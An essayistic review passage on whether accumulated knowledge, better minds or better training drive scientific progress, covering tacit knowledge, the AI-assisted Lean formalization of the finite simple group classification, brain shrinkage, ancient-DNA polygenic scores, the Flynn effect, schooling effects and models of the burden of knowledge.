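Even a well-written paper can leave out something essential. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. According to Collins, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The journals contained good instructions, yet Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got the laser to work without first spending time in a laboratory that had a working one.

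People who built the laser from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The chemist Michael Polanyi had introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know how to do but cannot put into words, or have not yet put into words.

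Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western laboratories took some twenty years, until the summer of 1999, to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. An editorial in Nature describes one of the missing tricks: the Russians greased the fine fibres that held up the sapphire.

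Each trick can be described in a sentence once someone has noticed it, so these cases mainly show that people leave out details they don't know are important. Collins makes the stronger claim that some knowledge may be impossible to write down even in principle. A student of algebra has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but may mean something else in the next equation. A complete list of such rules would become a list of every past use of x, and would still not tell the student how to use it next time. The laser and sapphire cases don't establish Collins's claim, but they suggest that a few days in the right laboratory can teach a scientist more than any number of papers.

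### A proof too long to teach

The symmetries of an object form what mathematicians call a group. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem that classifies finite simple groups fits in one sentence: each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

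The proof is long partly because mathematicians wrote it while they were still searching. According to an account quoted in EMS Magazine (2026), they had no overall strategy until the 1970s and kept finding new groups, so for much of that time nobody could state the full theorem. Daniel Gorenstein declared the proof complete in 1983. It still had a gap, which took another 1,221 pages to fill in 2004, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report.

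Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a shorter proof in the 1980s, now that they knew the answer. Gorenstein died in 1992, but his colleagues continued. They published the first volume in 1994 and expected the whole proof to run to about 5,000 pages. By 2023 they had reached the tenth volume and still hadn't finished. Lyons, Solomon, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith also wrote a 350-page outline of the proof, which Scientific American compares to CliffsNotes study guides.

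In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a version of the proof that a computer can check. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the original proof into Lean in 24 days. Axiom reports that most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for one group, and the company worked with Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that repairs the argument.

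We can now be confident that the classification is correct, but that doesn't make it easy to learn. The checked proof has 43.1 million lines, nearly 2,900 for every page of the original. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a similar expansion, from a reference work of about 7,500 pages to some 16 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that formal proofs are longer because authors writing for people skip many obvious steps, while Lean requires every one. Skipping those steps is much of what makes a proof readable. Thurston saw the same difference between confidence and understanding in the dispute over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, where he thought most critics did not doubt the result but wanted to understand why it was true.

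Checking can still help learners indirectly. Before Axiom finished, a team led from Tsinghua University had checked four of the theorems that the classification depends on. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the original papers used inconsistent notation, definitions and assumptions, and that to check the theorems, the team had to settle a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. Readers would otherwise have to resolve such inconsistencies themselves. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, also provide a map of the proof, which could help readers find the most important parts. And an author who wants to simplify an argument can use the computer to confirm that the simpler version works.

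Someone still has to find the simpler version and explain it, and Lyons and Solomon have been doing that slow work for about forty years. For now, a student who wants to understand the classification would do better to start with the 350-page overview than with the 43.1 million lines.

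## Have individual human minds become better thinkers?

A student who has learned calculus can find in seconds areas that Cavalieri had to work out one type of curve at a time. This may be only because the student inherited a better method. But if people have also become better thinkers since the seventeenth century, part of the growth of science came from better minds rather than accumulated knowledge.

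The claim that individual minds never improved can mean that innate capacity has stayed the same, or that even trained people think no better than their ancestors did. Skulls and ancient DNA provide some evidence about innate capacity, and intelligence tests provide evidence about trained ability for roughly the past century.

### Brain size since the Ice Age

Human brains nearly quadrupled in size in the six million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but they seem to have shrunk recently. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled the volumes of 985 skulls from the past ten million years. They fitted a line whose slope could change over time, and estimated that the latest change, when brains started getting smaller, happened about 3,000 years ago (95% confidence interval 5,000 to 1,000 years ago).

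Complex societies were spreading around that time. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that once people could rely on what others knew and make decisions as a group, they could manage with smaller brains, which use less energy. They draw a parallel with ants, whose brains grew in some species and shrank in others as their societies became more complex. If this is right, cumulative culture made individual brains smaller.

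Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reply that the data cannot show this. Only 23 of the skulls date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most, and they come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where farming and complex societies began at different times. More than half of all the skulls, 578, are in the most recent category, about 100 years ago. Of those, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not made the transition that supposedly shrank brains. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the modern human skulls from each century into a single value, they found no bend 3,000 years ago and no trend over the past 300,000 years.

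DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), removing one disputed collection and adding skulls from the sparse period. They also argued that averaging by century gives a single unusual skull from a poorly documented century as much weight as hundreds from a well-documented one. In the revised data, *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the Ice Age average 1,458 cubic centimetres and recent ones about 1,304. *Human brains have shrunk* puts the decline at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, roughly one standard deviation, and cites many earlier studies that found a similar decline, including one of 14,000 skulls.

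The date of 3,000 years ago still looks shaky, but the evidence that brains have shrunk since the Ice Age is much better. Smaller bodies explain some of the shrinkage, but only about 22 cubic centimetres of it, according to an estimate that DeSilva and colleagues cite.

We know much less about how this decline affected people's thinking. Jeff Stibel, who has also measured it, considers its effect on cognition unknown, according to PsyPost's *Brains are getting smaller in modern humans* (2021). Albert Einstein's brain, at about 1,291 cubic centimetres, was slightly smaller than the recent average in the revised data. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* places the decline after people had begun to think in symbols, and *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* notes that culture and technology did not get worse as brains lost about a tenth of their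 volume. This doesn't prove that smaller brains work just as well, because the ratchet could have more than made up for a small loss of ability. But bigger brains cannot explain why people know more than they did 10,000 years ago.

### Ten thousand years of genetic change

Ancient DNA bears on inherited ability a little more directly than skull size does. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years to find out which genetic variants natural selection had made more or less common.

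For complex traits they used *polygenic scores*. Geneticists first look for variants that are slightly more common in living people who, for example, do well on intelligence tests, and estimate an effect for each one. They then add up the effects of the variants that a person carries:

score = Σ (estimated effect of variant *i*) × (number of copies of variant *i*)

Akbari and colleagues calculated scores for the ancient genomes and tested whether the average had changed by more than migration, mixing and chance would explain. Over 10,000 years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence-test performance, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

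Migration can mislead this kind of study. If one population replaces another, every variant that differs between them changes in frequency, even without natural selection. Akbari and colleagues found overwhelming evidence of a change in the score for height when they left out their correction for ancestry, but the evidence disappeared when they included it. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, describes how an earlier claim about selection for height collapsed in 2019 for much the same reason.

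The researchers therefore rechecked the schooling result using effects estimated in East Asia, where patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those of ancient West Eurasia, and effects estimated from comparisons within families. The trend held up in both, although the family evidence was weaker, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.029. So selection probably did favour many of these variants, but it is much harder to know how they affected the people who carried them.

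It would be easy to read a rise of 0.74 standard deviations as 11 IQ points, because one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. But the figure refers to standard deviations of the score, which is only a rough predictor of how well someone does on a test. Suppose it accounts for 5% of the differences between people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The rise would then predict a gain of 0.74 × 0.22 × 15, or about 2.5 points. The true genetic change could be larger, since the score misses many variants that matter. It could also be zero, because a polygenic score is not a measurement of ability:

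- A score includes variants that don't cause the trait. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* lists several kinds, among them variants that had their influence in earlier generations. For instance, a variant might affect how parents bring up their children.
- The effect of a variant depends on the culture around it. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide genetic effects, reveal them or even reverse them. A variant that makes it easier to learn to read could not have had that effect before anyone wrote.
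- Selection may have favoured something else. The variants that raise the three scores overlap heavily with variants that reduce body fat and other risk factors for diabetes. The largest rise was in the score for household income, which no one could have measured in a Neolithic village.

Akbari and colleagues make several of these points themselves. They also could not tell whether selection had favoured cognitive abilities that help people do well at school or other traits that help, such as persistence. In Harvard's summary of the work, *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, Dutchen (2026) also writes that it is unclear what made each gene useful in prehistory. The results do not justify ranking living populations by their scores either, because effects estimated in one population often predict poorly in another.

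The study found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume. If brains did shrink in this region, the reason may not have been genetic, though a weak score could also have missed a genetic change.

Even taken at face value, the intelligence score changed too slowly to matter for the history of science. At its average rate over the 10,000 years, it would have risen by only 0.03 standard deviations in the four centuries since Cavalieri, and the actual trend over the last 2,000 years was close to zero. Akbari and colleagues cite a study of Iceland in which selection reduced the schooling score over the past century.

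### A century of rising test scores

Scores on intelligence tests have risen much faster than genes could change. When publishers revise an IQ test, they set the new average at 100, and people who take the old version usually score above 100. Psychologists call this rise the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples totaling almost four million people from 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013.

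| Type of test | IQ points gained per year | Gain over 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.41 | 41 |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 30 |
| Full scale (the overall IQ score) | 0.28 | 28 |
| Crystallized (vocabulary and other learned knowledge) | 0.21 | 21 |

The gains were not steady and became smaller in recent decades. But at the average full-scale rate, a typical person from 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013. Psychologists today use a score of about 70 as one sign of intellectual disability. People in 1909 ran farms, railways and businesses, so most of them cannot have been intellectually disabled in any ordinary sense. The tests must measure something narrower than the general ability to cope with life.

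In some countries the trend has since reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied Norwegian men's scores on the army's tests for military service. Scores rose for men born from 1962 to the mid-1970s, then fell for those born up to 1991. One explanation for the fall was that less able parents were having more children, and another was immigration. Either would change which families the recruits came from, but neither would make a younger brother score differently from an older one. Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore compared brothers, and found that the differences between them were enough to reproduce the rise, the turning point and the decline.

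Brothers have the same parents, so the cause must be something that changed over time within families, such as schooling, leisure or how young men approached the test. The study doesn't identify which, but it shows that a society can lose trained ability within a generation, as it can lose the knowledge of how to make a tool.

All this is compatible with IQ being highly heritable. Estimates usually fall between 50% and 80%, according to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*. Heritability concerns the differences among people in one population at one time. If schools improve for everyone, the average score can rise a great deal while genes still account for much of the difference between pupils.

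### Did general ability rise?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general ability that all the tests draw on. Higher scores could mean that this ability increased, or that people got better at particular kinds of question. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, worked out how to tell the difference. Their method rests on a model of how a person's score on each part of a test depends on underlying ability:

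score = τ + λ × ability + error

Here λ is how strongly that part depends on the ability, and τ is the expected score for someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. If ability is all that changed between two generations, τ and λ should be the same in both, so people of equal ability should get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to.

Suppose arithmetic and pattern puzzles both have a λ of 0.8, and ability rises by half a standard deviation. Scores on both should then rise by 0.4. If arithmetic scores instead rise by 0.1 and puzzle scores by 0.9, something besides ability must have made the puzzles easier. For instance, people may have become used to looking for patterns in abstract shapes.

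Wicherts and colleagues compared older and newer test results in five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. A rise in the underlying abilities could not by itself explain the score gains in any of them. Some of the gain may still be a real improvement in general ability, but we can learn little from the total about how large that part is.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) build on Flynn's own explanation that modern societies train people in abstract, analytic thinking. They point out that some of the largest gains were on Raven's Matrices, which psychologists had designed as a culture-free test of patterns in abstract shapes. They also describe IQ scores rising sharply in rural American towns early in the twentieth century, as schools, roads and railways arrived. The same happened in Guatemala half a century later, and more recently among the Tsimane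 of the Bolivian Amazon. Several things changed at once in these places, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of schooling.

### What another year of school adds

Studies of schooling can better isolate its effect on IQ. People who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but partly because children who do well are more likely to stay. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

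| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ability | People with similar scores in childhood who then had different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People born before and after a reform that made pupils stay at school longer | 2.1 |
| Cut-off date | Children of nearly the same age who are in different school years because of their birthdays | 5.2 |

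The average across the designs was about 3.4 points. The cut-off studies probably give the highest figure because they test children who are still at school and have just been practising. The reforms are better evidence of lasting effects, because a new law applies to strong and weak pupils alike and researchers usually tested the people affected as adults. Two points per year is a modest effect for one person but a large one for a country that adds several years of schooling for everyone. We can't simply multiply the effect by the number of years, though, since the tenth year of school may add less than the fifth.

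School does not improve every ability. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn to navigate forest or desert by going on foraging trips. Children who attend school often develop these skills less well. Standard IQ tests don't measure such losses, so they make the change look more one-sided than it was.

### New ways of thinking, or new tools?

A better score could mean that a person's mind works differently, or that it works the same way and the person has learned a useful method. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends the first explanation in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). Most researchers accept that culture gives us things to think about, and Heyes argues that it also gives us many of the mental mechanisms we think with. In her view, babies are born with powerful general-purpose learning and memory, an unusual tolerance of other people and a tendency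 to pay attention to them. Children then learn from the people around them how to imitate, use language and work out what others are thinking.

Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so natural selection has had little chance to produce a reading instinct. Yet a fluent reader who glances at a familiar word cannot help reading it, and learned this automatic mental process entirely from other people. Imitation and understanding other minds are more controversial examples, because many psychologists think babies are born with at least the beginnings of both.

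Counting is another example. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", while others counted on parts of the body, up to 10, 12, 17 or 28. The numerals most of the world now uses developed largely in India and reached Europe through Persia and the Islamic world. They let a schoolchild multiply 47 by 36 with a memorized table of single-digit products and a rule for lining up the results. Henrich and Muthukrishna call numeracy a "cognitive upgrade" that lets children solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not.

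They also cite evidence that language affects perception. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and in one experiment Russian speakers were faster than English speakers at telling such shades apart. Greek makes a similar distinction. In a task that did not involve words, Greek speakers' brains reacted automatically to a change between the two blues, while English speakers' brains did not. These effects are small, but they are hard to describe as someone choosing to use a tool.

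The opposing view is that culture provides tools and the mind that uses them stays the same. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) defend this view for number in *Number as a cognitive technology*. They tested the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers, not even for "one". When the Pirahã could see a row of objects, they easily laid out another row with the same number, but they made mistakes when they had to remember the number after the objects were out of sight. Frank and colleagues conclude that people without number words still understand exact quantities, and that the words help people keep track of a quantity, much as a written note would.

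Studies of literacy have found similar evidence. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), studied the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and often learn it at home, without going to school. This let the researchers separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. People who could read Vai did better on some tasks that resembled what they used the script for, such as writing clear letters. But literacy by itself did not make them better at reasoning or remembering in general. Schooling had wider effects, especially on how well people could explain their answers.

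The disagreement is partly about words, since a method someone has practised until it is automatic is both a tool and part of how that person thinks. But how far the improvement spreads is a factual question. If culture had improved the mind as a whole, learning one skill should help with many unrelated ones. The Vai results and the uneven IQ gains suggest that improvements are usually more limited. Still, some methods are useful for a very wide range of problems. Someone who has learned algebra can apply it to orbits, loans and chemical reactions.

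Culture also affects what people accept as a good reason. For more than 2,000 years, Chinese emperors employed specialists to interpret dreams and relied on them for important decisions. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that few people today have examined the evidence against dreams as a guide to the future. We inherited our doubts, as we did our numerals. People who start from better standards of evidence will reach better conclusions on many subjects, even if they reason no better. Those standards may matter more for science than anything an IQ test measures.

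### Which version of the claim survives?

Trained people do think better than people used to. An extra year of school raises test scores, sometimes for life, and people who have learned place value, algebra or how to run a controlled experiment can solve problems that their ancestors could not. This can fairly be called an increase in cognitive quality, although it is much smaller than the 28 points in the table would suggest if we read them as a gain in general intelligence. The same process that built up the knowledge also produced this improvement, because schools pass on methods as well as results. The students in Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan's game, by contrast, inherited recipes and got no better at discovering new ones.

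The claim about innate capacity is much better supported, at least for the period in which modern science developed. Four centuries is only about sixteen generations, and neither the skulls nor the DNA gives us reason to think newborns became more capable in that time. We can be less sure about the past 10,000 years. Brains probably got smaller while the genetic scores for test performance went up, and nobody knows how either change affected people's ability to think, so innate capacity could have risen or fallen a little before anyone invented writing.

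So scientific progress required better training, repeated in every generation, but not people born with better minds. A child born in Newton's village in 1642 but brought up there today would probably learn calculus at about the same age as their classmates, after as many years of school.

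## Does the cost of learning set a ceiling on what science can accumulate?

People are probably born no better at learning than they were four centuries ago, and they still have only one lifetime, but they have far more to learn before they can add anything new. Better textbooks and teaching make up for part of this. But if the amount to learn keeps growing faster than teaching improves, researchers will eventually spend their whole careers learning what is already known.

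### Two models with a ceiling

Mesoudi's first model is Henrich's with one change. The loss in copying is now proportional to what the group already knows, and it covers the effort of learning as well as the mistakes:

Δz̄ = −*a*z̄ + *b*(ε + ln N)

The gain stays the same from one generation to the next, while the loss grows with average skill, z̄. Improvement stops when the two are equal:

z_max = (*b*/*a*)(ε + ln N)

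With the values from the earlier example, 0.2 for *a* and 0.05 for *b*, a group of 100 starting from nothing gains about 0.26 in skill in the first generation. Skill eventually levels off at about 1.30, and each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap to that level.

A group of 10,000 would level off at about 2.45, not quite double the ceiling for a group of 100. Halving *a* doubles that smaller group's ceiling exactly, to 2.59, without adding anyone. Reaching 2.59 through population growth alone would take nearly 18,000 learners, and doubling the ceiling again would take over 500 million.

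Skill in this model is a single number that rises smoothly. Mesoudi's second model is closer to how mathematics works, because knowledge consists of separate steps and nobody can learn a step without the ones before it. Each person has 1,000 units of effort to spend in a lifetime. Learning an existing step costs 5 units, and each attempt to invent a new one costs 10, even if it fails. Someone who inherits *s* steps therefore spends 5*s* units on learning them and needs at least 10 more to try for another. Accumulation stops at about

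s_max = (lifetime effort − cost of an attempt) / cost of learning a step = (1,000 − 10) / 5 = 198

The formula makes it easy to compare different ways of raising the ceiling:

| Change | Steps that can accumulate |
|---|---|
| None | 198 |
| Ten times as many people | 198 |
| Inventing costs half as much | 199 |
| Learning costs half as much | 396 |
| People have twice as much effort to spend | 398 |

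Extra people do help in another way. Each step has 100 possible versions, some much better than others, and a larger population is more likely to find the best one. This benefit also levels off, at about 100 people, if learners can pick the best version of every step. If they instead copy everything from the most successful person, it levels off at about 1,000 people, and they copy that person's mistakes as well. Mesoudi suggests that later scientists might have copied Newton's alchemy in this way.

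Mesoudi also tried letting both costs fall as knowledge accumulates, as they might with better instruments, schools or printing. At the start of these runs, an attempt cost 200 units and learning a step cost 100, which would stop the chain at eight steps if the costs stayed fixed. Knowledge grew slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. By then each cost had fallen to one unit, the lowest he allowed, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 999 steps. He needed some minimum, because if learning were free there would be no ceiling.

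So in both models, making learning easier raises the ceiling far more than adding people does. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a*, or the effort a step takes, for a real science. Both models also assume that everyone has to learn the whole of a single line of knowledge. Mesoudi's comparison of the curriculum with history showed that British mathematics students come fairly close to doing that, but no one learns all of science. Mesoudi acknowledges that real knowledge has many lines, and that combining them is probably a major source of new ideas.

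### Longer training and narrower expertise

The economist Benjamin Jones starts from the same problem but lets researchers choose how much to learn. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, adds that researchers first have to climb up the giants' backs, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. They can respond by training for longer, by learning a narrower subject, or both. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) puts this as a simple product:

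training time = breadth of expertise × depth of knowledge

We can't measure depth directly, but we can infer it from training time and breadth. If researchers trained 10% longer and ended up with 10% less breadth, knowledge would have become about 22% deeper.

To find out whether training had become longer, Jones collected the ages at which 547 Nobel laureates and 286 great inventors did the work that made them famous. The average rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Using the American cases, Jones attributes about three of the eight years to an ageing population, since a country with more fifty-year-old researchers will have more discoveries by fifty-year-olds. He attributes the other five or so to people doing their best work later in life.

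The change came almost entirely at the start of careers. Jones estimates that great innovators typically became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and did not make up for the delay by producing more later in life. Over the same century, the age at which laureates received their highest degree rose by about four years.

The world wars offer a rough test of whether people need the training. Future laureates who had finished their first degree but not their last when war broke out completed their studies about two years later than others. They therefore seem to have made up the interrupted training instead of skipping it. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their great work two to three years later, but Jones found little such effect for the First World War.

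Jones then used 2.1 million patents granted in the United States to look for signs that inventors' expertise was narrowing. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25. Solo inventors also became less likely to change technical field from one patent to the next, by about 6% per decade. The age at first patent rose by about two-thirds of a year per decade. This figure is less certain, because he could find birth dates for only 7.5% of American inventors, all of whom had at some point worked independently.

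Inventors got their first patent at about age 29 in almost every field, from furniture to nuclear technology. But the average drug patent had 2.90 inventors, twice as many as the average patent for an amusement device. In fields where there is more to know, inventors seem to specialize more and work with others instead of studying for longer.

The microprocessor is one of Jones's examples. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. The project fell behind until Federico Faggin, who did, joined. A team can therefore get past the limit on what one person can learn. A team helps less when someone must understand two fields well enough to notice a connection between them, because there may be no such person to start the project.

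Later researchers have looked for the same burden in subjects that need little equipment, where rising laboratory costs can't be what delays people. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) examined the careers of 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. A companion study of economics covering 45 years, *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research* (Schweitzer and Brendel, 2021), found that researchers became older at their first publication.

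All these trends could have more than one cause, but the end of the Soviet Union provided something closer to an experiment. Western mathematicians suddenly gained access to a large body of research they had not seen, much more of it in some subfields than in others. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* compares the subfields where the Soviets had been strong with those where they had been weaker. After 1990, teams grew faster in the first group, and researchers there cited more Soviet work and became more specialized. This is better evidence than a long-term trend because most other changes in academic life would have affected both groups.

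### Could universities or revolutions explain the trends?

The way universities hire and fund people might have produced much of the pattern even if knowledge had not grown. If funders prefer established applicants and cautious projects that need a lot of labour, young researchers will start later and teams will grow. If so, reforming hiring and funding would do more good than better teaching. These practices could well explain part of the delay among Nobel laureates, most of whom were academics. They fit the patent data less well, because Jones found that teams grew in all 36 technical categories he examined, whether companies, governments or individuals owned the patents.

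The burden of knowledge can also shrink, because some discoveries make old knowledge unnecessary. In 1500 a European astronomer had to master Ptolemy's system, in which the planets moved on circles whose centres moved around larger circles. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, a new astronomer could ignore most of Ptolemy's system.

Jones found what may be a modern case in physics. In the early twentieth century, physicists began finishing their doctorates and doing their great work at younger ages. The age at which they did great work was lowest in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics was becoming established, and has risen since. None of the other sciences shows a similar dip, so Jones concludes that revolutions on this scale are rare.

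A scientific revolution also saves less learning than it might seem to. The people who make it usually have to know the old theory well enough to see what is wrong with it. Only later generations can skip the old theory, and they don't always do so. Students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, for example.

### Keeping up with more colleagues

Progress per person can fall simply because there are more colleagues to keep up with. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models a field as N researchers spread along a single line of knowledge. Each acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Researchers at the front use their turn to innovate, which moves them one step ahead, while the others use theirs to learn everything the leaders know.

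Suppose one researcher has just moved ahead. The chance that the next turn also belongs to that person, and so produces another innovation, is 1/N. Otherwise somebody catches up, which leaves two people at the front, and the chance on the following turn is 2/N. Then it is 3/N, and so on. This is essentially the birthday problem, which asks how many people have to enter a room before two of them share a birthday. On average, an innovation takes about √(πN/2) turns. The whole community takes N turns per unit of time, so

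speed = N / √(πN/2) = √(2N/π)

Progress therefore grows as the square root of the number of researchers. Each step forward uses exactly one innovating turn, so we can find the share of turns that go to innovation by dividing the speed by N:

share = √(2N/π) / N = √(2/(πN))

Nunn and colleagues print this share as 2/√(πN), which is too large by a factor of √2 and does not match their own formula for speed. The correct version gives these results:

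| Researchers | Steps forward per unit of time | Share of turns spent innovating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.08% |

This is the most favourable case, since everyone always knows who is ahead. Nunn and colleagues also consider a community in which nobody knows how much anyone knows, including themselves. Researchers decide at random whether to innovate or learn, and whom to learn from. Progress then has an upper limit, however many people join. Their formula gives a limit of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the speed of researchers who never learn from one another. To reach it, a very large community would have to spend about 28% of its time learning, whereas two researchers do best with about 5%.

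This slowdown is different from the one in Mesoudi's models. Here researchers can catch up in a single turn, however far behind they are, so learning doesn't take longer as knowledge grows, and knowledge never reaches a ceiling. Each researcher still contributes less as the field grows, because more of them are behind the front. Consistent with this, Nunn and colleagues cite Chu and Evans's finding that progress per person is slower in larger fields, even when the fields are equally mature.

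The model has only one line of knowledge, and Nunn and colleagues think a branching tree would be more realistic. Researchers would then gain a lot by specializing. If 10,000 researchers split into 100 separate fields of 100, each field would advance 8 steps per unit of time, for a total of 800 instead of 80 in a single field. But this holds only if the fields don't need each other's results. The microprocessor needed people from more than one specialty. For a step like that, researchers would have to learn from other fields, which would use up some of the time they had saved by specializing.

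### Are ideas harder to find, or only harder to reach?

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have a rival explanation for why each researcher now achieves less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* they treat economic growth as the product of two numbers:

growth = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's Law, but keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) quotes an estimate that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years. The country would have to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

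Economists sometimes call one version of this explanation "fishing out". People find the easy ideas first, so even a researcher who already knew everything discovered so far would have to work harder to find the next one. Making learning easier won't help much if this is the main problem, but it could help a great deal if the main problem is the burden of knowledge.

We can't tell from falling productivity alone which explanation is right. Nunn and colleagues note that output per researcher falls in their model even though every new step takes the same effort. Jones makes a similar point about his own theory. He adds that fishing out gives no particular reason to expect older inventors, larger teams or narrower expertise, but could be happening at the same time.

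Jones's figures suggest that later starts explain only part of the decline in what each researcher contributes. By his estimate, a research worker at the end of the twentieth century added about 30% as much to productivity growth as one at the beginning. Later starts reduced what an innovator could achieve in a lifetime by about 30%, which he counts as nearly half of the overall decline. But the effect of later starts multiplies with that of the other causes, so if researchers got those lost years back, they would still contribute only about 43% as much as their predecessors (0.3 divided by 0.7). Narrower expertise and harder problems may account for some of the rest.

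Research productivity may not have fallen. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. Firms that patented more still became more productive, by about as much as before. The decline was in growth that patents did not explain. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

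These results conflict with the older figures that Jones cites, in which patents per American research worker fell by about half after 1975. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because one may protect a breakthrough and another a minor adjustment. Shkliarevsky describes a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argues that productivity statistics do not reliably measure innovation either, and that a few selected industries cannot reveal a global trend. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, similarly complains that economists designed these statistics for an economy of wheat and steel. The claim that researchers need longer training is therefore safer than the claim that science as a whole is slowing down.

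### Do better tools raise the ceiling?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr is more optimistic. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), he answers the claim that people have already picked the low-hanging fruit by arguing that science keeps building taller ladders, that the tree is still growing, and that the best fruit may be near the top.

New instruments often let scientists make discoveries that were previously out of reach. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump. Their work led to early steam engines, which later helped inspire thermodynamics. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister designed a microscope lens that removed much of the blur and false colour, which let biologists see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography, which reveals the arrangement of atoms in a crystal, has contributed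 to more than 20 Nobel Prizes. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes Mokyr on the laser, which physicists used to detect gravitational waves and other scientists use to analyse proteins and Martian rocks.

Mokyr accepts that individuals may find it harder to master what is known. According to Conversable Economist, he replies that this happens because knowledge keeps growing, so it isn't a sign that growth is levelling off. That is true of the present, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling. In Mesoudi's models, knowledge also keeps growing as it gets harder to master, until it stops growing altogether.

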